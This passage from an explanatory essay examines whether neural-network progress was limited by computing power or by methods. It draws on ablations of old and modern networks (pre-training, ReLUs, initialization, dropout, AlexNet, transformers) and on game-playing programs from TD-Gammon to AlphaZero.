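| 2003 design, enlarged | 221 million | 128 |
| Modernized, one layer | 123 million | 53 |
| Modernized, 16 layers | 148 million | 32 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 148 million | 25 |

Making the old network seven times as large helped a good deal, but modernizing it helped much more, even with fewer weights, so the strong form of the thesis clearly fails here. The comparison puts the old design at a disadvantage, because Sun and Iyyer enlarged it only once and did not look for the best settings at each size. But its five-word window would have limited its performance at any size. Even the 16-layer modernized network had a perplexity of 87 when it was limited to three words of context.

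The window was short partly because of hardware; according to Sun and Iyyer, the machines of the time had limited it to five words. On modern GPUs, widening it to 50 words brought the perplexity down to about 40. Most of the other improvement depended on changes in method. The 16-layer network's perplexity rose to 660 when they removed its skip connections, and to 419 when they replaced its optimizer with ordinary gradient descent. Both figures are worse than that of the small 2003 network, so the additional layers were useless or harmful without the methods that made them trainable. Better starting weights might also have made the deep network trainable, as they did for Xiao and colleagues on images, but Sun and Iyyer did not test this.

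The modernized network did better than the transformer when both were given fewer than 20 words of context. With longer passages it fell behind despite its size and modern training, because it lacked the transformer's ability to connect any word directly to any earlier one. On a test in which the last word of a passage is predictable only from the wider context, the modernized network got 0.4% right and the transformer 31%.

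### A transformer on a 1970s minicomputer

Some hobbyists have done the reverse by running modern designs on very old machines. In 2026, dbrll's *ATTN/11* trained a transformer on a PDP-11, a minicomputer of the 1970s. The network had 1,216 weights and fitted into 32 kilobytes of memory. It learned to reverse a list of eight digits without mistakes after 350 training steps, which took five and a half minutes. The same programmer had earlier trained a neural network to compute XOR, a simple logical function, on an IBM computer from 1965.

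Careful programming greatly reduced the running time. The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours. Setting different learning rates by hand for different parts of the network cut this to an estimated two and a half. The final version, which used assembly language and replaced decimal fractions with scaled whole numbers, was about 70 times as fast as the first on the same type of computer.

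The project proves very little about the compute-bottleneck thesis, though Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* takes it as a demonstration that not every task needs an enormous data centre. An ordinary program can reverse a list in one line, and by a rough count training took about 20 million arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what NETtalk used in 1987. The programmer also knew in advance that the design would work and tested it on a modern computer first. A researcher in 1975 would have had to invent the transformer, and success at reversing eight digits would have given them little reason to expect that the same network, made billions of times larger, could write an essay.

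## How much the later fixes contributed: activation functions, initialization, dropout and normalization

Reruns such as Karpathy's show that modern methods greatly improve old networks, even on the original problems. Whether this weakens the moderate form of the compute-bottleneck thesis depends on what each method does. Faster computers could have replaced a method that only saves time, but they are a much poorer substitute for one that makes up for missing data or one without which training fails.

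### Unsupervised pre-training

The pre-training method that Hinton and two colleagues published in 2006 treats each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, with visible units v that hold the data and hidden units h. Tóth and Grósz, in *A Comparison of Deep Neural Network Training Methods for Large Vocabulary Speech*, give the formulas. Every combination of unit states has an energy,

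E = −Σ w_ij·v_i·h_j − Σ b_i·v_i − Σ a_j·h_j,

where w_ij is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and a and b are constant terms. Combinations with lower energy are more probable. Training makes the real data more probable by changing each weight in proportion to

(average of v_i·h_j on the data) − (average of v_i·h_j on the network's reconstruction of the data).

After training one layer, the program uses that layer's outputs as the data for the next. Once every layer has its starting weights, ordinary backpropagation trains the whole network on labelled examples.

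Tóth and Grósz compared this method with two simpler ones on 28 hours of Hungarian broadcast news. One adds a layer at a time and trains the network briefly by backpropagation after each addition. The other replaces the saturating units with ReLUs and skips pre-training. All three gave similar word error rates, but training times for a network with five hidden layers differed widely.

| Method | Pre-training | Main training |
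|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machines | 48 hours | 14 hours |
| One layer at a time | 9 hours | 11 hours |
| ReLUs | None | 14.5 hours |

A one-line change to the units replaced the 2006 Boltzmann method and took less than a quarter of the time. The exact ratio means little, because the Boltzmann method has no clear stopping point and other groups ran it for much longer or shorter periods.

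Speech researchers at first credited pre-training with the success of deep networks. Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014) report in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that networks trained from random weights did nearly as well as pre-trained ones. They describe the new speech networks as quite similar to those of twenty years earlier, but with more computing power, more recordings, better training procedures and typically 10 to 100 times as many weights. This is close to the moderate form of the thesis. However, they also report that networks with a single hidden layer do worse than deep ones with the same number of weights. The Berkeley group would probably have gained less from a faster machine if it had kept using the extra power to widen one layer instead of adding more.

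Pre-training remained useful when labels were scarce. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) trained ReLU networks on NORB, the collection of toy photographs, and varied the share that had labels. Pre-training helped a lot when few images had labels and not at all when every image had one. They also predicted the star ratings of restaurant reviews, using 10,000 reviews with ratings and 300,000 without. The typical error was 0.75 stars with pre-training and at least 0.83 without.

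Krizhevsky and colleagues left pre-training out of AlexNet in 2012 to simplify their experiments, though they expected it to help. After AlexNet won without it, most researchers with large labelled datasets dropped the method, about six years after its introduction. It still helped fully connected networks on small datasets; Lin and colleagues found a strong benefit on CIFAR-10 in 2015.

### Starting weights scaled to the width of a layer

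Pre-training raised the question of what had been wrong with ordinary random weights. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio looked for the answer by tracking each layer's outputs and gradients during training. They also derived a rule for choosing better initial weights, assuming units like tanh, whose slope is about 1 for small inputs.

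1. A unit with n inputs adds up n products. If the weights have variance V, the variance of its total input is n·V times the variance of the signals coming in.
2. To keep the signal the same size on its way up, n·V must equal 1.
3. On the way back down, each unit adds up error signals from the n′ units above it. To keep the error signal the same size, n′·V must equal 1.
4. Both conditions can hold only if the layers have the same width. As a compromise, Glorot and Bengio set V = 2/(n + n′), which they got by drawing each weight evenly from the range ±√(6/(n + n′)).

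Researchers had usually drawn weights from the range ±1/√n, which gives n·V = 1/3. Each layer then cuts the average squared error signal to a third. For layers of equal width, the new rule makes the starting weights 1.7 times as large.

The table shows how often networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units misclassified test images. The "shapes" were computer-generated pictures of one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses, in nine combinations. The program could draw as many as needed, so a shortage of data cannot explain the errors on them.

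| Task | Logistic sigmoid, usual weights | Tanh, usual weights | Tanh, scaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 82.61% | 27.15% | 15.60% |
| MNIST digits | 2.21% | 1.76% | 1.64% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 57.28% | 55.90% | 52.92% |
| Small ImageNet photographs, ten categories | 70.66% | 70.58% | 68.57% |

The larger starting weights cut errors on shapes by over two-fifths but made little difference on digits. The logistic sigmoid, the activation function in the 1986 backpropagation paper, did little better than guessing on shapes. Early in training, the outputs of the last hidden layer fell almost to zero, where the sigmoid is flat and passes back very little error signal. Networks with four hidden layers slowly recovered, but those with five never did in these experiments. A faster computer would have been enough to train the four-layer networks, but perhaps not the five-layer ones.

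LeCun and colleagues had already published much of this remedy in 1998. They advised setting the variance of the starting weights to one divided by the number of inputs, which is the condition in step 2. For layers of equal width, this is the same as the 2010 rule.

AlexNet didn't follow either rule. Its builders drew the initial weights in every layer with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the 2010 rule gives about 0.016 between two layers of 4,096 units and a larger value between smaller layers. The network learned anyway, so the exact scale of the initial weights was not critical in an eight-layer network with ReLUs.

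### Rectified linear units

A ReLU outputs max(0, x), where x is its total input. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs, so the error signal passes through an active unit without shrinking. It also takes less computation than tanh, which needs exponentials.

Kunihiko Fukushima used rectifying units in 1969, and Glorot and colleagues cite recurrent network models from the 1990s that also had them. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, arrived at them through the theory of pre-training. They imagined replacing each on-off unit with infinitely many copies that had the same weights, each slightly less likely to switch on than the one before. The number of copies that are on then rises with the input almost as the output of a ReLU does. The machines learned better features for recognizing toys and faces with rectified linear units than with on-off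 units.

The slope of a ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so an inactive unit passes back no error signal and its weights don't change. Glorot and colleagues tested whether this hurts learning by trying softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve whose slope is never zero. On NORB, the error rate fell from 17.68% to 16.40% as they sharpened the bend in the curve until it became a ReLU. They suggested that learning goes well as long as some units in each layer are active.

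Their comparison with tanh, here without pre-training, covered four collections of very different sizes.

| Collection | Training images | Error with tanh | Error with ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.57% | 1.43% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 52.62% | 50.86% |
| NORB toys | 233,000 | 19.29% | 16.40% |
| Distorted handwritten characters | 82 million | 36.46% | 32.64% |

ReLUs won every time, but by only 14 digits in 10,000 on MNIST. The gains were larger on the two bigger collections.

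In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) trained speech recognition networks on 300 hours of telephone conversations, again without pre-training.

| Hidden layers | Word error rate with tanh | Word error rate with ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.7% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 23.6% |

In *On Rectified Linear Units for Speech Processing*, Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues found that ReLUs made training faster and simpler and also improved results on new speech. A ReLU network with two hidden layers slightly outperformed a tanh network with four hidden layers and 1.76 times as many weights. But the team stopped every run after two passes through the recordings, when the largest networks could still have fitted the training data better. If ReLUs mainly speed up learning, the tanh networks might have caught up with more training.

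### AlexNet's design and what each part added

AlexNet combined ReLUs with several other changes, and its builders measured some of them separately. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has eight layers of weights. The first layer applies 96 filters (sets of shared weights) of 11 by 11 pixels, moving four pixels at a time. The second has 256 filters of 5 by 5, and the next three have 384, 384 and 256 filters of 3 by 3. Max-pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers. The sixth and seventh layers are fully connected, with 4,096 units each, and the eighth scores the 1,000 categories. Two GPUs each held half of the filters and exchanged results only at certain layers.

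*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* lists the new features of its network by the team's estimate of their importance, with ReLUs first. The team tested ReLUs on a smaller problem by training a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 until it misclassified only 25% of the training images. The network reached that error rate six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh, even though the team had chosen the fastest learning rate for each.

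At the same ratio, AlexNet would have needed about a month of training with tanh units instead of five or six days. A single month-long run was possible in 2012, but a team that waits a month for each result can try very few designs. At Schmidhuber's rate of hardware progress, a sixfold speedup is equivalent to about four years of hardware improvement.

Dropout reduced overfitting. Each time it processes a training image, the program sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. Because any unit may be missing, each has to be useful in combination with many different sets of other units. For test images, the program uses all the units and halves their outputs, which roughly averages the predictions of the networks formed by dropping different units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The team reported that AlexNet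 overfitted substantially without dropout, but gave no error rate for that version.

The network also used a form of normalization that researchers later abandoned. It divides each output by (2 + 0.0001·S)^0.75, where S is the sum of the squared outputs of five neighbouring filters at the same position, so strong responses dampen each other. The table gives the effects the team measured. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's best guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which its five best guesses are all wrong.

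| Change | Cut in top-1 error | Cut in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, on two GPUs | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Response normalization | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Overlapping pooling regions | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Random changes to the colour and brightness of training images | Over 1 point | Not given |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches of each test image | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |

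Depth also mattered. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 points, although each contained no more than 1% of the weights.

The team's winning entry in the 2012 contest averaged seven networks and had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, 8 points below the runner-up. The top-5 effects in the table add up to 4 points, about half of that lead, and 1.2 of those points came from doubling the filters, which made the network larger. The other half probably came from choices whose effect on top-5 error the team did not report, such as ReLUs, dropout, the altered training images, and training a large convolutional network on a million photographs.

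### Swapping one part at a time

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) filled part of this gap in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*. They used a close copy of AlexNet but shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels and halved the fully connected layers. Training then took about a day on one GPU, so they could test dozens of variants, usually changing one thing at a time.

Among these was batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had introduced in 2015. During training, the program calculates the mean m and standard deviation s of a unit's values over the current batch of examples, and replaces each value x by

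g·(x − m)/s + b,

where training also adjusts g and b. This keeps the values in a workable range throughout training, while well-chosen starting weights do so only at the beginning. The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for four activation functions.

| Activation function | Without batch normalization | With batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 47.1% | 49.9% |
| Tanh | 40.1% | 44.8% |
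| None | 38.9% | 38.4% |
| Logistic sigmoid | Training failed | 47.5% |

Tanh units did only slightly better than no activation function, though the network without one still had max-pooling and so wasn't purely linear. With the logistic sigmoid, the activation function of 1986, the deep network's error never began to fall, even though all these networks started with carefully scaled weights. With batch normalization, a technique from 2015, the same sigmoid network learned from photographs and slightly outperformed the ordinary ReLU network.

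Mishkin and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the training set, so the benefit of ReLUs can be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute or data. A ReLU network of half the width reached 41.6%, more than the full-width tanh network. Halving the width cuts the arithmetic to between a quarter and a half, so on this task ReLUs were worth at least a two- to fourfold increase in compute. The tanh network trained on all 1.2 million images did about as well as a ReLU network would have done with 450,000, judging by ReLU results of 39.3% with 400,000 images and 42.5% with 600,000.

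These estimates may overstate the benefit of ReLUs, because all the activation functions were tested with the same learning rate and schedule, which suited the ReLU network. A test of batch normalization shows how much such settings can matter. When Mishkin and colleagues added it to GoogLeNet, a more intricate network, accuracy fell from 61.9% to about 60%. They had not made two changes that Ioffe and Szegedy made when they introduced the technique, which were to weaken other measures against overfitting and to change the learning-rate schedule.

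Mishkin and colleagues then combined the improvements that added little or no computation, including a better activation function, a different pooling rule and a smoother learning-rate schedule. These raised accuracy from 47.1% to 53.0%. Doubling the width of the original network, with no other change, raised it to 53.3%. For a network of this kind, several years of small improvements therefore raised accuracy about as much as using two to four times the arithmetic, as the moderate form of the thesis predicts. But the benefit of width soon ran out. A network four times as wide as the original reached 56.3%, and one more than five times as wide reached 56.5%.

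### Ablations on language models

The most recent tests of this kind use transformers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues swapped parts of a small transformer (3.6 million weights) for alternatives. They report compute-equivalent gains, meaning how many times as much compute an older method needs to match a newer one.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
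|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each block of layers | Normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |

None of these gains reaches a factor of two, which hardware delivers in about eighteen months at Schmidhuber's rate of progress. The gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed the changes in activation, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, or 2.7 by a different way of measuring, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original because the other parts don't suit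 it. Removing one fix at a time from a modern network and combining the losses therefore tends to overstate what the fixes contributed.

These results are less informative about the fixes of 2006 to 2015, because even the older version of the transformer had a non-saturating activation function and normalization. Some changes matter far more than a factor of two. For example, Sun and Iyyer's modernized language model became useless without its skip connections.

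Gundlach and colleagues also tested dropout on an LSTM trained on web text. Its prediction error, measured as log perplexity, was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. A network that sees new text at every step hardly overfits, so dropout only slowed its learning.

### Savings in compute, savings in data, and failed training

The fixes did different kinds of work, and some of them cost computing time instead of saving it.

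| Fix | Main benefit | Cost | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised pre-training | Replaces labels; makes deep sigmoid networks trainable | Up to several times the training time | Schmidhuber, 1991 |
| Scaled starting weights | Prevents slow or failed training in deep networks | None | LeCun and colleagues, 1998 |
| ReLUs | Save compute, about sixfold in AlexNet's test | None | Fukushima, 1969 |
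| Dropout | Replaces data | About twice the training steps | A forerunner around 1990, according to Schmidhuber |
| Batch normalization | Prevents failed training with sigmoids; adds a few points with ReLUs | A little extra arithmetic | Rescaling of the input pixels only, by 1998 |

ReLUs fit the moderate form of the thesis best, because a researcher without them could have gotten most of the same benefit by waiting a few years for faster hardware. Dropout fits it worst, because it uses compute to get more out of a limited number of labels and stops helping when data is plentiful. Its importance in AlexNet is therefore evidence that data was scarce in 2012.

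Pre-training, scaled initial weights and batch normalization can each determine whether a deep network learns at all, but they are largely substitutes for one another, so their importance is weaker evidence against the thesis than it seems. Glorot and Bengio noted that sigmoid networks with pre-training did not get stuck as randomly initialized ones did, and batch normalization also made sigmoid networks trainable. Cireşan and colleagues showed on digits and Chinese characters that tanh units with weights of a reasonable size needed neither. A researcher in 1995 needed only one of several remedies, and the simplest was to multiply the starting weights by about two.

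### Did the fixes have to wait for fast computers?

Some of these ideas were decades old, yet few people used them. One possible reason is that their usefulness depended on compute, since they helped little on the early benchmarks. On MNIST, scaled weights removed 12 errors in 10,000 and ReLUs removed 14, differences small enough to be chance. When Karpathy put ReLUs into the 1989 digit reader, they made no substantial difference. A researcher in the 1990s who tried either idea on the standard problem would probably have seen nothing worth reporting.

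The benefits became obvious on harder tasks, which needed much more computing. Glorot and Bengio chose their learning rates after 5 million training steps with ten images each. With about 5 million weights, one such run on the shapes takes roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, over 500 times as much as LeNet-5's entire training. It would have taken nearly four years on LeNet-5's processor, and a proper comparison takes many runs. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that some recent improvements look modest in small networks and become large only in big ones, so researchers with little compute may overlook them.

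The opposing case is that the rule for starting weights can be derived without a computer. It follows from a few lines of algebra about variances, and Hochreiter had done a closely related calculation in 1991. Nair and Hinton arrived at ReLUs through a theoretical argument about Boltzmann machines, not by trying hundreds of activation functions on a fast machine. Glorot and Bengio set out to explain why pre-training worked so much better than random weights, and they would have had less reason to ask without the 2006 method. On this view, a new idea, pre-training, drew people back to deep networks, and they then found simpler fixes that made pre-training unnecessary.

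Small experiments could also have revealed some of the benefits. AlexNet's builders saw the sixfold speedup in a four-layer network trained on 50,000 tiny images, because they measured how quickly the network learned instead of its final accuracy. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the combined gain from newer activation functions, normalization and position encoding hardly changed with the size of the network. A few laboratories had enough compute in the 1990s. The Berkeley speech group's largest run in 1999 took at least as much arithmetic as one of Glorot and Bengio's runs on shapes, but it trained a network with one hidden layer, where neither scaled weights nor ReLUs would have mattered much.

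The two cases are consistent if inventing a fix and recognizing its value are different problems. The early dates in the table show that these fixes could be invented with little compute, but their value was much easier to recognize with hard tasks, large networks and quick experiments. For ReLUs, that recognition came more than forty years after Fukushima. The timing also supports this reading. Speech researchers began using GPUs in 2009, and scaled weights, ReLUs and dropout all caught on between 2010 and 2012, as the moderate form of the thesis predicts. But the revival that began with pre-training in 2006 had also brought more people into the field by then, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much was due to faster machines and how much to more researchers.

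## Game playing: TD-Gammon, and why chess and Go took twenty more years

Games largely rule out a shortage of labelled data as a rival explanation. A program can generate training games by playing against itself, limited only by computing time, and nobody has to label the results because the rules determine who won. If a self-taught network succeeds at one game and fails at another, the reason must lie in the compute, the method or the game itself. By about 1993 a small neural network played backgammon almost as well as the best people, while similar networks in the 1990s did badly at chess and Go. Neural networks overtook the best players of those games only in 2016 and 2017.

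### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race 15 pieces each around a track of 24 points. A piece that lands on a single enemy piece sends it back to the start. Each turn has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves each, which gives several hundred continuations. Programs therefore could not look far ahead and had to judge positions well with very little search.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM first tried to teach a network this judgement from labelled data. His program Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad, playing at a strong intermediate level. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes Neurogammon's successor, which learned by playing against itself.

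The simplest version of TD-Gammon received only the board position. At each point, four input units per player recorded the number of pieces: one unit for a single piece, one for two or more, one for exactly three, and one that grew with any further pieces. Six more units recorded captured pieces, finished pieces and whose turn it was, bringing the total to 198. These fed 40 hidden units, or 80 in most later versions. Four outputs estimated each player's chances of an ordinary win and of a "gammon", which counts double.

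To choose a move, the program scored the position after every legal move and took the best one for the side to play. After each turn it adjusted every weight w by the rule

change in w = α × (Y_next − Y_now) × (g_now + λ·g_previous + λ²·g_earlier + …).

Here Y is the network's estimate of the outcome. Backpropagation computes g, the gradient of that estimate with respect to w at each position so far. The learning rate α sets the step size, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the correction reaches back to earlier positions.

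Suppose the network gives White a 0.50 chance of winning, and a 0.58 chance one turn later. The first estimate now looks 0.08 too low. Suppose also that α is 0.1, λ is 0.5, and some weight has a gradient of 0.3 at the current position, 0.2 at the previous one and zero before that. The weight then changes by 0.1 × 0.08 × (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.0032, which pulls the earlier estimates towards the later one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_next, so if White wins from a position rated 0.9, the difference is 0.1. Only this last step brings in outside information, which spreads back towards the opening over many games. This method is called temporal-difference (TD) learning.

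The network started with random weights, and its first games sometimes lasted thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit enemy pieces, avoid leaving its own exposed, and build blocking positions. After 200,000 games, the network with 40 hidden units was about as good as Neurogammon without having seen any expert moves. The new idea was the training signal, since the network had one hidden layer of saturating units and used the backpropagation of 1986.

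### Results against grandmasters

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade and the probability of being hit. From version 2.0, the program also considered the opponent's possible replies to its most promising moves.

| Version | Year | Training games | Lookahead | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1991 | 300,000 | Own move | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
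| 2.0 | 1992 | 800,000 | Own move and reply | Leading tournament players | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1993 | 1.5 million | Own move and reply | Robertie | Lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.1 | 1998 | Over 6 million | One move further | Davis | Lost 8 points in 100 games |

These matches were too short to show steady progress. The result of a game with a doubling cube typically varies by about three points, so an average over 40 games is uncertain by about half a point per game. The improvement from version 1.0 to version 2.1 was less than a quarter of a point.

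Rollouts are better evidence. A computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average result of each possible move. By this measure, version 2.1 lost 0.163 points a game through imperfect moves in its match against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and Robertie lost 0.188 through his. Top players also copied the program. For thirty years nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a piece from the 6 point to the 5 point, but they largely abandoned the move after TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured another.

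Tesauro's later tests of his early networks show how their play improved with scale. The networks had no hand-made features, and each played 10,000 games against Pubeval, a program he had trained on expert preferences and released to the public. The network with 10 hidden units won 50.7% of its games, the one with 20 won 55.7%, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. The largest network had four times as many hidden units as the smallest and had trained on four times as many games, so its training had taken roughly 16 times as much arithmetic. By Tesauro's conversion, the improvement was worth about 330 rating points, most of the 400-point gap between an average player and a world-class one.

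Hand-made features helped too. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (Tesauro, 1994) attributes the program's near-championship strength, in its abstract, to networks with these features. But version 2.1 also had twice as many hidden units as Tesauro's best bare-board network, over seven times as many training games, and deeper search, so we can't credit its strength to the features alone. Search mattered less than in chess programs. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that the program's judgement rivalled that of human experts even without lookahead.

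TD-Gammon 2.1 took modest compute to train. It had about 16,000 weights, not counting those for the hand-made features. It scored about 20 positions on each of about 55 turns in 1.5 million games, for a total of roughly 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, or 20 times LeNet-5's total. The processor that trained LeNet-5 could have done this in two months. Nearly nine-tenths of the arithmetic went into choosing moves, which produced the training data.

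### The dispute over why it worked

Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, doubted that the learning method deserved the credit. Working at Brandeis University in 1996, they trained a network of almost the same design with 20 hidden units, using neither backpropagation nor temporal differences. Their method was hill-climbing:

1. Start with a champion whose 3,980 weights are all zero.
2. Make a challenger by adding a small random number to every weight.
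3. Play two pairs of games between them. The dice are the same in both games of a pair, but the players swap sides.
4. If the challenger wins at least three of the four games, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. Otherwise, keep the champion as it is.
5. Repeat, and later require five wins out of six, then seven out of eight.

After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, and their best players won about 45%. They believed this was about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks. They concluded that TD-Gammon's success came from self-play and the nature of backgammon. If so, TD-Gammon was weak evidence for the power of neural-network training, and a faster computer would not have been enough to repeat its success in other games.

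Tesauro had never tested the 1992 networks against Pubeval, so the two sets of results were hard to compare. He ran that test for *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998). The network with 20 hidden units won almost 56% of its games, which he called a "massive performance discrepancy" with the 40% to 45% in the other set of results. He estimated the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, at least as large as the gap between an average human player and a world-class one.

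Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached 41% against Pubeval. When the network stopped improving, its weights were still so small that every hidden unit was operating on the nearly straight middle part of its curve. Such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, as if it had no hidden layer. It could learn that a certain point is good to hold, but not that the point's value depends on where the other pieces are. Pubeval was also a weighted sum, and the hill-climbing networks did not match it.

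In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) softened their claim, accepting that temporal-difference learning gave "some advantage" but still denying that it was essential. Hill-climbing had also proved unreliable, as only one of ten further runs with the original settings produced a competitive player. All ten succeeded when the program waited until challengers were winning often enough before making the contests harder.

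Tesauro was right about the gap between hill-climbing and his own method, and it matters for the compute-bottleneck thesis because a faster computer would probably not have closed it. Each round of hill-climbing took at least two games, so 100,000 rounds took at least 200,000 games, twice as many as Tesauro's network of the same size had needed. Hill-climbing did worse despite the extra games, and then it stopped improving.

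Pollack and Blair made a good case that backgammon is unusually easy to learn through self-play. They took positions from games between copies of their network and played each out 200 times. As long as the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. Almost every move therefore had consequences the network could learn from, whereas in many other games an early blunder decides the result.

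Tesauro had given similar reasons. Dice lead the program into many different positions, while a program playing itself at chess or Go may repeat a narrow set of games. Backgammon pieces normally move only forward, so even random games end. Small changes in a position usually cause small changes in the chance of winning, so a network can approximate that chance more easily. A simple weighted sum of the inputs already plays backgammon better than a human beginner, and the network learned this sum first. Tesauro expected such a sum to play chess and Go much worse than a beginner, because the value of a piece in those games depends more on the pieces around it.

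### Go and chess in the 1990s

Researchers soon tried the method on Go, in which players surround territory by placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A typical position allows about 200 moves, and even beginners sometimes look 60 moves ahead. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1993), Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski reported experiments on the 9-by-9 board that beginners use. They had to add randomness to the choice of moves because Go has no dice.

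Their plain network had 82 inputs, 40 hidden units and one output, much like Tesauro's. It took 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program. By a rough count, this was about four times as much arithmetic as Tesauro's bare-board network needed to reach a strong intermediate level at backgammon. Computing power therefore doesn't explain why Tesauro's network did better.

Schraudolph and colleagues greatly reduced the training needed by designing a better network. They used convolution and built in the rule that swapping the colours reverses the evaluation. The network predicted who would own each point rather than only the final score, which gave it 81 pieces of information per game. It had fewer than 500 weights and narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, about 1/220 as many as the plain network needed. The amount of arithmetic fell by a smaller factor, because each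 shared weight is used in many multiplications.

Training against other programs worked even better, up to a point. After 2,000 games against Wally, the network began to learn Wally's peculiarities and got worse against a commercial program, The Many Faces of Go. After another 1,000 games against Many Faces, it could reliably beat that program at a low playing level. This was still weak play, since even the best Go programs in 1993 were barely better than a human beginner.

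Chess programs already played very well without neural networks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining up to 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a hand-designed formula. Deep Blue is a good example of Moravec's thesis, but it made it harder for neural networks to succeed at chess, because they had to compete with very fast search.

Sebastian Thrun tried to combine the two in NeuroChess, which he described in *Learning to Play the Game of Chess* (1995). The program trained a network with temporal differences, on games that began with grandmasters' moves and continued with its own. It won about 13% of its games against GNU Chess, an ordinary program whose search routine it shared. Thrun noted that running the network took about a hundred times as long as running an efficient hand-made formula. A chess position has about 35 legal moves,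 but a well-organized search needs to examine only about six of them for each extra turn of lookahead. A program that is a hundred times slower therefore looks between two and three fewer turns ahead. A faster processor would not have closed this gap by itself, since it would also have sped up the rival program.

*KnightCap* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 1998) describes a chess program that avoided the problem by omitting the hidden layer. The program scored positions with a weighted sum of thousands of hand-made features and learned the weights by a version of temporal-difference learning adapted to deep search. Starting with sensible values only for the pieces, it rose from a rating of 1650 to 2150, about master level, in 308 games over three days on an internet chess server. Its designers found that self-play worked much less well than games against varied opponents. Temporal-difference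 learning could therefore work in chess on 1990s computers, but this program relied on search, expert features and other players, and was barely a neural network.

### What had changed by AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Later that year AlphaZero used nearly the same method to beat the leading programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute with the rough count for TD-Gammon.

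| Program | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | 1993 | 6 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 30 million |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | 3.7 × 10²² | 600 million |
| AlphaGo Zero, largest version | 2017 | 3.4 × 10²³ | 6 billion |

Nobody could have trained AlphaGo or AlphaZero in the 1990s. Even at its full measured speed, the 1997 supercomputer ASCI Red would have needed about 56 years to train the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and over 1,000 years to train AlphaZero. By comparison, the same machine could have trained AlexNet within weeks.

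Methods had also changed. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a position by playing many games from it to the end. Unlike a plain rollout, it stores the results in a tree of moves and mostly explores moves that have done well or have seldom been tried. Go programs improved quickly because the search did not need a good formula for judging positions.

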